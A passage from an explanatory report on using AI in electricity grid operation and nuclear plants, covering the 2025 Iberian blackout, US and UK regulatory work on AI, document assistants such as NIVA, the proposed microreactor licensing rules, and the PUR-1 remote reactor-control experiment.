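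PJM began with a simpler tool, a chatbot that searches its manuals and market rules. After several months of tests, Walter and colleagues found that it was imperfect but could save staff a lot of time. Employees can check its answers against the documents, which makes this a good first use of a language model.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal shows when operators' decisions can help and when they come too late. AI was not among the causes that the official investigation identified. According to ENTSO-E, the 49-member panel concluded that many factors had interacted, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that disconnected. The official timeline runs roughly as follows:

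| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:07 and 12:19 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate, and operators take steps to calm them |
| 12:32 | Voltage begins to rise quickly and smaller generators disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | The first large block of generation disconnects |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Protection opens the alternating-current lines to France |
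| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

Operators had about ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the rapid rise in voltage. The measures they had taken against the oscillations, such as reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, had also pushed voltage up. As with disconnecting line A in the earlier example, solving one problem made another more likely. An advisory tool that simulated each measure's effect on voltage might have been useful in those ten minutes, although nobody can know whether it would have changed the outcome.

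The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large loss of generation. That was too little time for an operator to diagnose the problem and respond, or to check an AI's proposal, so only automatic equipment could have acted fast enough.

Automatic equipment acted but didn't stop the collapse. As frequency fell, relays cut off customers to restore the balance between generation and demand. This is the standard response to low frequency, but it tends to raise voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Generators also disconnected to avoid damage from high voltage. When a generator disconnects, the grid loses its output and any reactive power it was absorbing, so voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

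Faster protection would therefore not have been enough. Generators and other equipment need to control voltage automatically before it becomes dangerous, and their protection settings must keep them connected long enough to do so. According to Digital Substation's summary, the panel found a systemic failure of voltage management rather than a technology problem. Engineers and operators have to agree on the settings and reserves beforehand, and check that the automatic responses don't counteract one another.

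A learning system could have reacted within 27 seconds, but it would have had little relevant data to train on, because Europe had never had a blackout caused by a cascade of high voltage. Engineers could have simulated one, but only with accurate models of how thousands of generators would respond. They could also have used those models to correct the conventional settings.

People have more time to make decisions once the grid is down. During the hours of restoration, operators had to restart power stations and reconnect customers in small steps to keep generation and demand in balance. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator wants the Spanish grid operator to exercise more control over the power stations responsible for restoring supply. The regulator also warned that the restoration process has never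 been fully tested.

ERCOT lists restoration after a blackout among the possible uses of reinforcement learning. The AI would have to learn almost entirely from simulations, and in Spain those simulations would rest on a procedure that nobody has tested from start to finish. Testing the power stations and the procedure would help operators straight away and give engineers the data they need to judge whether an AI's restoration plan could work.

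## Operating nuclear plants

What an AI may do in an operating nuclear plant depends first on how the plant's safety analysis classifies the equipment the AI can affect. A grid operator, by contrast, can bring in a new forecasting tool with little outside review.

Under US rules, equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it during an accident to keep coolant in the reactor system, to shut the reactor down safely, or to limit the release of radioactive material. International standards use graded categories, with A for the most important functions. Most turbine equipment falls outside the US definition and gets roughly the treatment it would get in any power station.

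In a pressurised water reactor, steam generators use the reactor's heat to turn water into steam for the turbine. An ordinary controller keeps the water in each steam generator near a target level, and the protection system shuts down, or "trips", the reactor if the level falls too low. An AI could in principle choose the controller's target, because the trip would still work if the AI chose badly, but it could not choose the trip level.

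US design criteria require engineers to separate control from protection, but shared sensors make this difficult. Suppose four sensors measure the water level, any two low readings trip the reactor, and the controller also uses sensor 1. If sensor 1 sticks at a high reading, the controller cuts the water supply and the real level drops. Sensor 1 still reads high, so it can't provide one of the two low readings needed for a trip. If sensor 2 is also broken, sensors 3 and 4 can still trip the reactor. A plant with only three sensors would have just one working sensor left, which isn't enough to trip the reactor.

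An AI that replaced the controller would depend on the same arrangement. It could read the protection sensors through a one-way isolation device but could not send signals back to the voting logic.

### Predictable behaviour and shared faults

The main standards for digital safety equipment are IEEE 7-4.3.2 in the United States and IEC 60880 internationally. Both were written for conventional software, but the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) suggest them as a starting point for AI. Designers who follow such standards aim for software that gives the same output for the same inputs and finishes within a known time. For example, a protection computer might repeat one fixed sequence of instructions every 50 milliseconds.

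A neural network can meet that requirement if its weights are fixed, because it then does the same multiplications and additions each time. A system that keeps learning during operation can't, since the same reading may produce a different output later. Language models usually don't meet it either, because their answers vary in length and often in content.

Verification is a bigger obstacle for the frozen network, because reviewers can't trace each requirement to the part of the software that carries it out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) that engineers can validate deep networks only by testing their performance and by other indirect methods, which may rule out deep networks for uses that require formal verification. Proofs about small networks only partly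 solve this problem.

The standards and the regulators' policies also deal with common-cause failure. Suppose each of the four level channels misses a real low level once in 100 demands, independently of the others. The reactor fails to trip only if at least three channels fail together:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

Independent faults in the four channels cause four failures per million demands. If all four channels run the same software, an error that hides one low level in 10,000 would disable them all at once. This would add 100 failures per million demands, 25 times as many as the independent faults cause.

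US policy therefore generally requires an owner to assume that such an error disables the digital protection system during each accident in the safety analysis. The owner must then show that the plant could cope, for example with equipment of a different type or with an operator who has enough time to act. Engineers can sometimes avoid this assumption for a very simple device by testing every possible input. A network that reads 20 sensors, each with 100 distinguishable values, has 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to test.

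AI outside the protection system gets less scrutiny but is still reviewed. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC consider an AI that helps operators make decisions in a reactor control room, which no standard specifically covers. They would expect the owner to gather the standards for control rooms, software and classification, find where these don't fit AI, and cover the gaps, perhaps with conventional equipment that the standards already cover. For a software tool, they would also consider whether it could introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether anyone could verify its output by other means.

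### The US gap assessment of October 2024

In June 2023 the NRC began to check whether its regulations and guidance allowed for the use of AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, covered more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. According to the NRC's summary, the report found the framework "generally sufficient", with some areas where more guidance might help.

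The Southwest Research Institute did the analysis. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, its analysts asked whether AI could fall within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether a reviewer could use the guide to evaluate AI. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, roughly one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories.

| Category | Potential gap |
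|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The wording assumes that a person does the task |
| Special computations | Reviewers have too little guidance for judging calculations made with AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | The list of systems to test may omit AI |
| Habitability | Guides protect people in the control room, whereas a highly autonomous plant might need to protect mainly equipment |
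| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The wording assumes that people do the routine checks (the largest category) |
| Software for safety-related uses | Existing guides are adequate, but AI may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some work for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should learn if AI takes over some of their tasks |

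Suppose a guide describes an operator starting a backup pump when an alarm sounds, which is an implied manual action. An AI could start the pump sooner, but a reviewer would have to decide whether its action is equivalent. It may not be, because an operator might know that a maintenance crew was working on the pump. Nobody wrote a check for maintenance work into the guide because any operator would make it.

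The testing gap is easier to miss. The list of systems that staff test before a plant starts up might include the feedwater pumps, valves and level controller, but not an AI that chooses the controller's target, because no plant had one when the NRC wrote its testing guide. The owner could then pass every test with the AI switched off, and the AI would first have to handle a sudden pump failure with the reactor at full power. The analysts expected any AI in a safety system to undergo full testing, including tests of software malfunctions, and wanted cybersecurity tests for all AI.

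The regulations contain fewer conflicts than the guides. Most require an action but don't specify who or what must complete it. They are also flexible about methods of calculation, except that models of emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (how well metal resists cracking) must be based on physics.

Southwest Research thought a few new guides on shared problems, such as data quality and rare events, would be more practical than revising 71 existing guides to cover AI. It also wanted designs that detect inputs very different from the training data and stop abnormal outputs from spreading to other systems.

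### What the NRC has done since

In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* reported that the NRC was considering one central guide. By September, an internal group had compared nine options, according to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025).

The group preferred five of the options: a technical report, a research letter, interim guidance for staff, a desk guide and a universal AI guide. It was less keen on revising the existing guides one by one, relying on outside AI standards, changing nothing, or writing new regulations. It recommended that each subject area choose the document that suits it, beginning with uses that plants are close to adopting, such as online monitoring. That seems sensible, since an inspector and a cybersecurity reviewer need different things, but a plant owner would have no single place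 to find the guidance. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

The NRC does not appear to have issued AI guidance for plant owners since then. Its web page *NRC's Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new name for AI, lists the agency's achievements as of November. The list includes a steering committee, a strategic plan and a workshop, but no such guidance.

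The most useful preparation may be a mock review in which Argonne National Laboratory applied for approval of an AI monitoring tool and Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise. The tool monitors equipment that purifies liquid sodium, a coolant in some advanced reactors, at an Argonne test facility. It compares sensor readings with a physics-based model, treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault, and calculates which component or sensor is most likely to be faulty.

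Sandia's reviewers asked how the team had set the prior probability of each fault and the threshold for reporting one. These settings can matter more than the accuracy of the physics. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of cases with a blocked trap (the part that collects impurities) and in 2% of cases without one. If 1% of traps are blocked to begin with, the symptom raises the probability to:

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 31%

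If only 0.1% are blocked, the same symptom means about a 4% chance of a blockage. Given identical readings, a tool with a 25% threshold would raise an alarm in the first case but not in the second.

The reviewers also asked how removing a faulty sensor would affect the results, and how staff would know when to recalibrate the tool. Vilim and colleagues concluded that applicants should know the criteria in advance and that the required accuracy should be based on how the tool affects the safety of the whole system. They warned that the best-performing model may not give the safest system. The final report was due in early 2026, but the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* still listed it as a draft that March.

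The NRC's proposed overhaul of reactor licensing may bring broader change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the 553-page proposal as possibly the most consequential in a generation. It implements an executive order directing the agency to encourage new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

The overhaul would change the rules on plant modifications and add optional software requirements, but neither would help much with AI in an existing plant. The new route for modifications requires a failure probability that nobody can supply, and the software requirements would apply only to plants that closely follow an earlier design.

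### The IAEA and the UK regulator

The IAEA's report draws on specialists from many countries but doesn't represent a consensus among their governments. It advises owners to ask why they need AI and what makes it better than other technologies, much as the nuclear regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job. Most proposed applications are still pilots, according to the report. A separate publication covers safety and security, so owners can use this report to plan a project but not to justify one to a regulator.

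Britain has relied more on trials. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through an example together before anyone applies for approval. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency ran a first sandbox on two cases, a robotically operated glove box and the use of AI to support or challenge claims about structural integrity, according to ONR's *End of project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023). World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that the regulators found "limited established relevant good practice" against which to judge AI.

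A second sandbox, on computer vision and data classification, ran from September 2025 to March 2026 with just over £261,000 of government money, according to ONR (2025). ONR (2026) announced the results in May. ONR's project report, *Regulatory sandboxing*, is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team will assess any real application. The consultancy Adelard has also helped ONR with two research reports, one on a safety framework for AI and one on a route map for regulating and deploying it.

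Rules can be "generally sufficient" while good practice is "limited", because a regulation can require reliable protection even if no one has agreed on what evidence would show that a neural network is reliable. The US and British regulators are both trying to fill that gap with worked examples. The British trials involved companies from the start. US industry representatives asked the NRC to do the same, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

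Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants in an international project tried the same approach by writing a mock safety and security case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

### What plants use now

*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that nuclear plants were focusing on uses of AI that are not safety-related. The most common of these uses now is searching documents with AI assistants.

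Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for the US nuclear fleet in August 2026. It developed NIVA with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), one part of NIVA uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer questions, and the other finds records of similar events at other plants. Early users, including Constellation, which operates 21 reactors, took part in a six-month pilot.

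Assistants of this type usually work in two steps. A search model converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds passages with similar numbers, so a search for "pump shaking" can find a report that mentions only "excessive vibration". A language model then writes an answer from those passages. NIVA's answers include citations so that staff can check them against the original records, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

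Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that AI has been available to nearly all 94 US reactors this year and that most have used it. Nuclearn, another supplier of document tools, says it has more than 65 US partners. According to the report, people oversee both companies' language models, which "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Atomic Canyon's founder says in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the aim is to help workers do more, not to replace them.

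The IAEA describes several other uses, many of them still pilots. In training, language models summarise documents, write exam questions and adapt explanations to a learner's level. These tools teach from text and don't run the control room simulator, although a group of reactor owners described AI for operator training at the NRC's 2024 workshop. In maintenance, some models look for unusual sensor readings. Others go through inspection data, most of which shows no flaws, and mark areas for an inspector to examine.

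| Tool | What it can influence | Who checks it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document assistant | How engineers interpret rules and past events | The person who asked, using the citations | A relevant record that the search didn't find |
| Training assistant | What staff learn and how examiners test them | Instructors | A plausible error in a rarely used procedure |
| Equipment monitoring | Which equipment gets attention first | Monitoring analysts, with operations and engineering staff | A fault that produces no alert |
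| Inspection analysis | Which data an inspector studies closely | The inspector | A flaw in data that the AI passed over |

One model in regular use predicts how much moisture the steam carries out of a boiling water reactor. Too much moisture can damage the turbine and expose workers to more radiation. Staff use the predictions to plan fuel reloads and schedule operations, so although the model doesn't control any equipment, it affects how the reactor runs for months. Its developers built in physical constraints and stressed the need for specialist knowledge, partly because nuclear datasets tend to be small.

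### How accurate the assistants are

No independent test of NIVA's accuracy appears to be public. Atomic Canyon reported earlier that its search model, developed with Oak Ridge, ranked the correct result in the top five about 93% of the time and in the top ten about 98%.

These figures cover the search but not the written answer. A language model that reads only the top five results lacks the right document for seven questions in 100. If it answers 97% of the others correctly, about 90% of all its answers are right. The 97% is made up for illustration, and the real figure could be higher or lower.

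Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) noted that the industry had no standard way to compare such tools. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory planned to release a benchmark within about six months. A public benchmark would help even if a supplier had co-written it, provided that others could run it. Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026), at Texas A&M University and elsewhere, still treat invented answers as a problem to solve, and *RADIANT-LLM* describes the nuclear document assistant they built to address it. Austin's *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), which presented EPRI's pilot to the NRC in March, warned on its first slide that all the screenshots showed unverified output.

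Citations let a user catch an answer that misstates its source, but they don't show what the answer left out. Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant whether a type of valve has failed at other plants. The assistant describes three failures accurately but misses a fourth, in which the valve cracked. The engineer could check every citation and still not know to look for cracks.

A plant can measure how often its AI search assistant misses past events by choosing 100 that its engineers know well and using the assistant to search for each in ordinary words. If it misses five, the true miss rate is probably between 2% and 11%. That rate may be acceptable for background reading, but an engineer deciding whether safety equipment is fit for service would need a second search by another method.

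Mistakes will matter more with NIVA's third assistant, a troubleshooting tool that Atomic Canyon planned to pilot later in 2026. It will suggest which part of a piece of equipment may have failed and guide staff through the diagnosis. Engineers are supposed to check each suggestion against plant records before they touch anything. The records can show that a pump's bearing has failed before, but engineers will also need measurements from the pump to tell whether the bearing is the problem now.

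### Turbine maintenance and reactor trips

In the turbine example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, an AI with no connection to the reactor's controls can make reactor trips more likely by cutting maintenance. Suppose the AI finds that a yearly valve test has revealed no faults in eight years and recommends testing every three years instead. An engineer checks the same records and agrees, but there may have been no faults because the yearly test kept the valve moving freely.

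With fewer tests, the valve begins to stick and the turbine trips more often. When the turbine trips while the reactor is at high power, the reactor loses the main outlet for its heat, so the protection system normally shuts it down. The control rods have to drop, and the cooling pumps have to keep running.

Suppose the reactor used to trip once every two years and now trips once a year, and that the shutdown fails once in 100,000 demands. The expected rate of failed shutdowns rises from one in 200,000 years to one in 100,000. The risk is still small, but it has doubled without any change to the reactor or its protection system.

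The mistake would be hard to detect at a single plant. Over three years the plant would average three reactor trips instead of one or two, but even on the old schedule it would have three or more about 19% of the time. A group of 20 similar plants would average 20 trips a year instead of ten, and on the old schedule the chance of having 20 or more in a year would be only about three in 1,000. A company that runs many reactors can detect the mistake within a year, but if it changed the schedule everywhere at once, it would have had about ten extra trips by then. Changing the schedule at half the plants first would halve the extra trips and leave the other plants for comparison.

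## Remote and autonomous reactors

Operators and protection systems at existing nuclear plants have to act after many kinds of fault, and the safety analysis relies on those actions. Some developers of small reactors want a core that stays safe without any action by an operator. A company could then run the reactor from a distant control room or leave most of its operation to software. US rules began to accommodate such reactors in 2026. In July of that year, researchers in Idaho used AI to adjust the power of a small research reactor in Indiana.

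### How a reactor can do without an operator

Feedback is one of the two main physical effects that help keep a reactor safe without human action. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from balance. Power is steady when reactivity is zero and rises when it is positive. In many designs, reactivity falls as the fuel gets hotter. Suppose a control rod moves out and adds 0.2% of reactivity, and each degree of warming removes 0.004%. Once the core is 50 °C hotter, the two changes cancel out and the power stops rising without anyone intervening.

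The other effect depends on size. Fuel that has run for a year still gives off about 6% of full power just after the chain reaction stops. This decay heat falls to about 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day.

| Time after shutdown | Large reactor (3,000 megawatts of heat) | Microreactor (10 megawatts of heat) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 180 megawatts | 600 kilowatts |
| 1 hour | 30 megawatts | 100 kilowatts |
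| 1 day | 13 megawatts | 44 kilowatts |

A small core can lose 100 kilowatts of heat through its vessel wall to the surrounding air. Removing 30 megawatts takes pumps or a large supply of water, and someone or something has to keep them working.

### A safe reactor can have an unreliable AI

A safety analysis that credits no operator action describes how the core, coolant and vessel behave when nobody intervenes. It may not cover a controller that makes things worse. If an AI slowly withdrew enough control rods to add 4% reactivity, the core in the example would warm by 1,000 °C, from 700 °C to 1,700 °C. Designers often take 1,600 °C as the limit for coated-particle fuel.

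The designer therefore has to show that the reactor tolerates the worst commands the AI can send, or restrict those commands with mechanical stops and an independent trip. If the designer succeeds, the reactor is safe however the AI behaves, so the reactor's safety is not evidence that the AI works.

A project at the University of New Mexico's Institute for Space and Nuclear Power Studies (2026) involves both kinds of claim. Its "walk-away safe" microreactor design would produce 1 to 10 megawatts of heat, and liquid sodium would circulate through it without pumps. The researchers also used a digital twin, a computer model of the plant, to train neural networks to control the reactor. The design's walk-away safety does not depend on how often those networks fail.

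The evidence for such controllers is limited. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) notes that researchers have explored learning-based controllers for reactors since at least the 1990s. Most studies train and test a controller for one plant. Many judge it by its error on a single run, but an owner would need to know how often the controller succeeds over many independent scenarios.

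The owner needs that evidence even if the regulator doesn't. If an AI shuts down an Arctic town's only reactor in January, the shutdown releases no radiation, but it leaves the town without heat. The town needs a backup supply, and the owner needs to know how often the town will have to use it.

Physicists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences proposed the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), whose core can't sustain a chain reaction by itself. An accelerator outside the core fires protons at a heavy-metal target, which releases the neutrons that keep fission going. If the beam is turned off, the chain reaction dies away, although the decay heat remains. The power is roughly proportional to the beam current divided by 1 − k, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in the core leads to. If k drifted from 0.97 to 0.98, the power would rise by half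 even with the beam unchanged.

The full ADANES system, which would also recycle used fuel, is still a plan. In 2021, China began building a much smaller plant called CiADS in Huizhou to demonstrate that an accelerator can drive a reactor core. Success would be evidence that the accelerator and core work together, but an AI operator would still need its own tests.

### Part 53: operators without individual licences

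In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors in decades (NRC, 2026). It took effect on 29 April and is open to any reactor technology, whereas the older rules were developed around large water-cooled plants. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the rule came more than a year before Congress's deadline.

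Part 53 creates a category called self-reliant-mitigation facilities. In the version the NRC proposed in 2024, a plant qualified if it could meet the dose limits and get through every event in its safety analysis without human action, and if its defence in depth did not rely on human action either. The final text seems less strict about defence in depth. In slides on the rule, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry group, welcomes flexible language about defence in depth and operator actions as an improvement.

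These plants can use generally licensed reactor operators. At existing plants, the NRC examines and licenses each operator individually. Under a general licence, the rule itself authorises anyone who completes the company's approved training and stays qualified. The company must still keep training records, and the Nuclear Energy Institute complains that this paperwork has hardly shrunk.

Operators keep some duties under the 2024 proposal, which required that they be able to receive data from the plant, shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are, send out maintenance staff and carry out their part of the emergency plan. The safety analysis doesn't rely on the operator's shutdown, but it is still an override, and an operator will want it most when the AI is misbehaving. Like any stop control, it needs a signal path that bypasses the AI's software.

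### Part 57: which reactors would qualify

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed a further set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) describes reactors that produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. Some would be shipped in containers, already fuelled, to remote communities, military bases or disaster areas.

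To qualify, a design would have to meet two criteria. The first is that a severe accident would expose a member of the public to no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts). An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources. In calculating the dose, the applicant has to assume unfavourable weather, the failure of one piece of safety equipment, and a person who stands at the worst spot outside the boundary and takes no protective action. The NRC stresses that 1 rem is a test of the design, not a dose it considers acceptable.

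Applicants can choose between two ways of calculating the dose. They can use a maximum hypothetical accident, which is a severe release that is physically possible, however unlikely. Or they can use a maximum credible accident, which leaves out unrealistic assumptions, but they then have to justify each omission with more analysis. The NRC accepts that two identical reactors could therefore have different site boundaries. For example, if the hypothetical accident gives 1 rem at 400 metres and the credible one releases a quarter as much, the second boundary could be at 200 metres, assuming the dose falls with the square of the distance.

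The hypothetical accident suits an AI-controlled reactor better because it assumes a release regardless of the cause. If an applicant wanted to rule out an accident as not credible because the AI would prevent it, they would have to show how reliable the AI is, and nobody has a method for calculating that.

The second criterion limits the fuel to 10 tonnes of heavy metal, mostly uranium. The NRC added it because even a large conventional reactor could meet the dose criterion if its site were big enough. Less fuel means less radioactive material to release and, in the NRC's view, less decay heat. The large reactors the agency compared hold between 71 and 154 tonnes at the start of a fuel cycle, one large molten-salt design holds about 43, and none of the other designs holds more than 9.3.

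Mass is only a rough guide to decay heat because decay heat depends mainly on power. An hour after shutdown, a 10-tonne core that had been producing 1,000 megawatts of heat would still give off 10 megawatts, 100 times as much as the microreactor in the table. The NRC set no power limit so that larger reactors with good safety features could qualify, but it asked the public whether a limit based on heat would work better than one based on mass. A heat limit seems the more direct test for a reactor that is supposed to cool itself.

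An executive order required the NRC to issue the final rule by 23 November 2026. The NRC does not appear to have done so by early December, so the details of Part 57 may still change. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the first major reactor rule completed under that order was a different one, in late October, which lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects.

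### Remote and autonomous operation under Part 57

Part 57 would distinguish three arrangements that people often confuse. Remote monitoring means observing plant data from outside the site, without moving anything in the reactor. Remote operation means commanding the reactor from outside the site, where the control room could also be. Autonomous operation means that the plant runs and stays safe without human intervention, commands from outside or "active control system input".

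Read literally, the last definition fits a reactor regulated by its own physics much better than one controlled by an AI. An AI that moves control rods is an active control system, and one that runs in a distant data centre also sends external commands. A developer that calls its AI-controlled reactor autonomous may therefore have to apply for it under a different category. The NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, so the final rule may clarify how such reactors are classified.

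NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a summary on the agency's website, says the rule would adjust staffing and qualifications to reflect a smaller role for operators and, like Part 53, provide general licences for them. A company could write its own fitness-for-duty programme, which covers matters such as drug and alcohol testing, if the reactor needs no operator action to keep the radiation dose within 1 rem, or if no credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could push the dose above that limit.

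These conditions are different. A reactor might need no action after a fault and still be vulnerable to a wrong action, like the core whose rods an AI withdrew. For drug testing, a company might reasonably rely on either condition. Before it gives an AI control of the rods, it needs to meet both, substituting the AI's worst commands for the operator's mistakes.

### The case for lighter rules

The best argument for lighter rules is that the hazard is smaller. An NRC official told Power Magazine that the risks of these reactors would be closer to those of research and test reactors, which universities already run, some of them in cities. Many of the designs rely on gravity and natural circulation and need little or no operator action when something goes wrong.

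Fixed staffing costs also add far more to the cost of each megawatt-hour at a small plant. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, which costs $1 million a year at $200,000 each. For a reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts of electricity for 90% of the year, that adds about 13 cents per megawatt-hour. For a one-megawatt reactor running as often, it adds about $127, which may be more than the electricity is worth. If the post doesn't improve safety, the rule that requires it mainly keeps small reactors from competing with diesel generators.

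The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save the industry and the agency a net $3.8 billion to $11.8 billion, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. The agency expects to license a reactor within 6 to 12 months of accepting a complete application.

### What would replace staff and inspectors

The NRC stations full-time inspectors at large reactors but does not expect to do so at these. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, described the approach to Power Magazine as "inherently safe, but not inherently ignored." The agency would use targeted inspections and oversight of performance in place of a full-time inspector.

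A fair objection to remote operation is that nobody may notice a slow change that no sensor measures. Even a design that needs no operator action for days after an accident needs maintenance for decades. If snow blocks the air inlet that cools the microreactor and the reactor shuts down, 100 kilowatts of decay heat will warm its 50 tonnes of metal and graphite by about 7 °C an hour. A margin of 200 °C lasts more than a day, which is enough time for a crew six hours away, provided they know about the problem. A person on site would see the snow, but a remote operator needs a working sensor or camera and a connection that keeps working through the same storm.

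One remote team may also have to watch many reactors. If a grid disturbance set off alarms at 20 of them and each reactor took 25 minutes to deal with, a single operator would need more than eight hours to get through them all. That delay is acceptable if no reactor needs help, but dangerous if the analysis was wrong about one type of fault, because the error would apply to all 20.

Mass production makes such shared errors more likely. Under certain conditions, Part 57 would let the owners of factory-built reactors adopt a change that the NRC had approved for the manufacturer, without amending their own licences. This would save much duplicate work and could bring a safety improvement to every site quickly. But a faulty AI update could reach 200 towns just as quickly and shut down all their reactors in the first cold week. The manufacturer could reduce the risk by updating ten reactors first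 and waiting through a winter before updating the rest.

Inspectors who visit occasionally would depend on records. If the manufacturer updated the AI every month and an inspector came twice a year, the inspector would never see 10 of the year's 12 versions running. The inspector would need an audit trail that the AI can't edit and a way to confirm remotely that the approved version is running.

Other provisions would let applicants redefine terms such as "safety-related" if their safety analysis justified it, and choose an industry quality programme instead of the NRC's own requirements. According to the NRC's summary, permits could also cover sites in population centres. Each provision may be reasonable for a reactor that really can't give anyone a dose of more than 1 rem, but an error in the accident calculation would weaken the case for most of these provisions at once. The fuel limit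 gives some protection against such an error.

### The PUR-1 experiment

PUR-1 is a research reactor beneath the Purdue University campus in Indiana. Its core of 16 fuel elements sits in a pool of water that circulates by itself. Its power is roughly 10 kilowatts, which the website Tomorrow's World Today compares to that of ten microwave ovens. PUR-1 was the first US reactor licensed for fully digital controls, which makes it a convenient place to test software.

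Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (13 July 2026) reports that a team from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically. The experiment linked the reactor in real time with high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The team calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the commands through the laboratory's data platform, DeepLynx.

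The team started with a conventional digital control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The team aimed to hold the power steady and reduce small fluctuations. Nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand during the demonstration, and the reactor's own safety controls could override the system throughout. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives the same account.

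The announcement does not give the power range, duration, delay or control error, and no technical paper on the run appears to be public. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the AI kept the power steadier than the conventional loop did.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the equipment limits what a remote controller can do. Two separate systems share the reactor pool. The reactor's own controls send data out through a data diode and accept no commands from the twin. The twin can send commands only to a test rig with its own controller and motor, which moves the auxiliary rod. It cannot move the three main control rods. The auxiliary rod, made of indium foils in a sealed plastic container, changes the reactivity slightly as it displaces water.

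The limit on how much reactivity the rod can add matters more for safety than the quality of the AI. In a typical reactor, suddenly adding 0.05% of reactivity makes the power jump by about 8% and then climb by less than 1% a second, which leaves the protection system ample time to act. Suddenly adding more than about 0.65% can multiply the power within a fraction of a second. An AI that can move only a weak rod can't add that much, whatever it has learned.

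Theos and colleagues want the twin to receive data, calculate a response and return a command in under one second. In separate tests at Purdue, encrypting and sending up to 2,000 signals took about 390 milliseconds on average. If returning the command took as long, about 220 milliseconds would remain for the calculation. The detailed simulations take 2 hours for the neutrons and 8.6 hours for heat and flow, so the live twin has to use fast approximations that the team prepares in advance.

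When the connection drops, an estimator predicts the reactor's state from a simple model, and the conventional controller can use the predictions in place of measurements. This works until something happens that the model doesn't account for, such as an operator moving a main rod during the outage. When measurements are available, the estimator compares them with its predictions and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. With the example threshold in the paper, 5% of normal readings would trigger the alarm. At one reading a second, that is three false alarms a minute, so the software can count alarms over a longer period before treating them as a sign of trouble.

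Purdue has also designed a controller with more autonomy. In slides from March, Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describes software that identifies what the reactor is doing, forecasts the effect of each permitted action and chooses the one with the highest score. Hand-written rules restrict which actions the software may consider, and it discards any action whose forecast breaks a safety limit. The forecasts come from a neural network, so the safety-limit check is only as reliable as that network, and the reactor still needs its separate protection.

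### What a 10-kilowatt reactor can show

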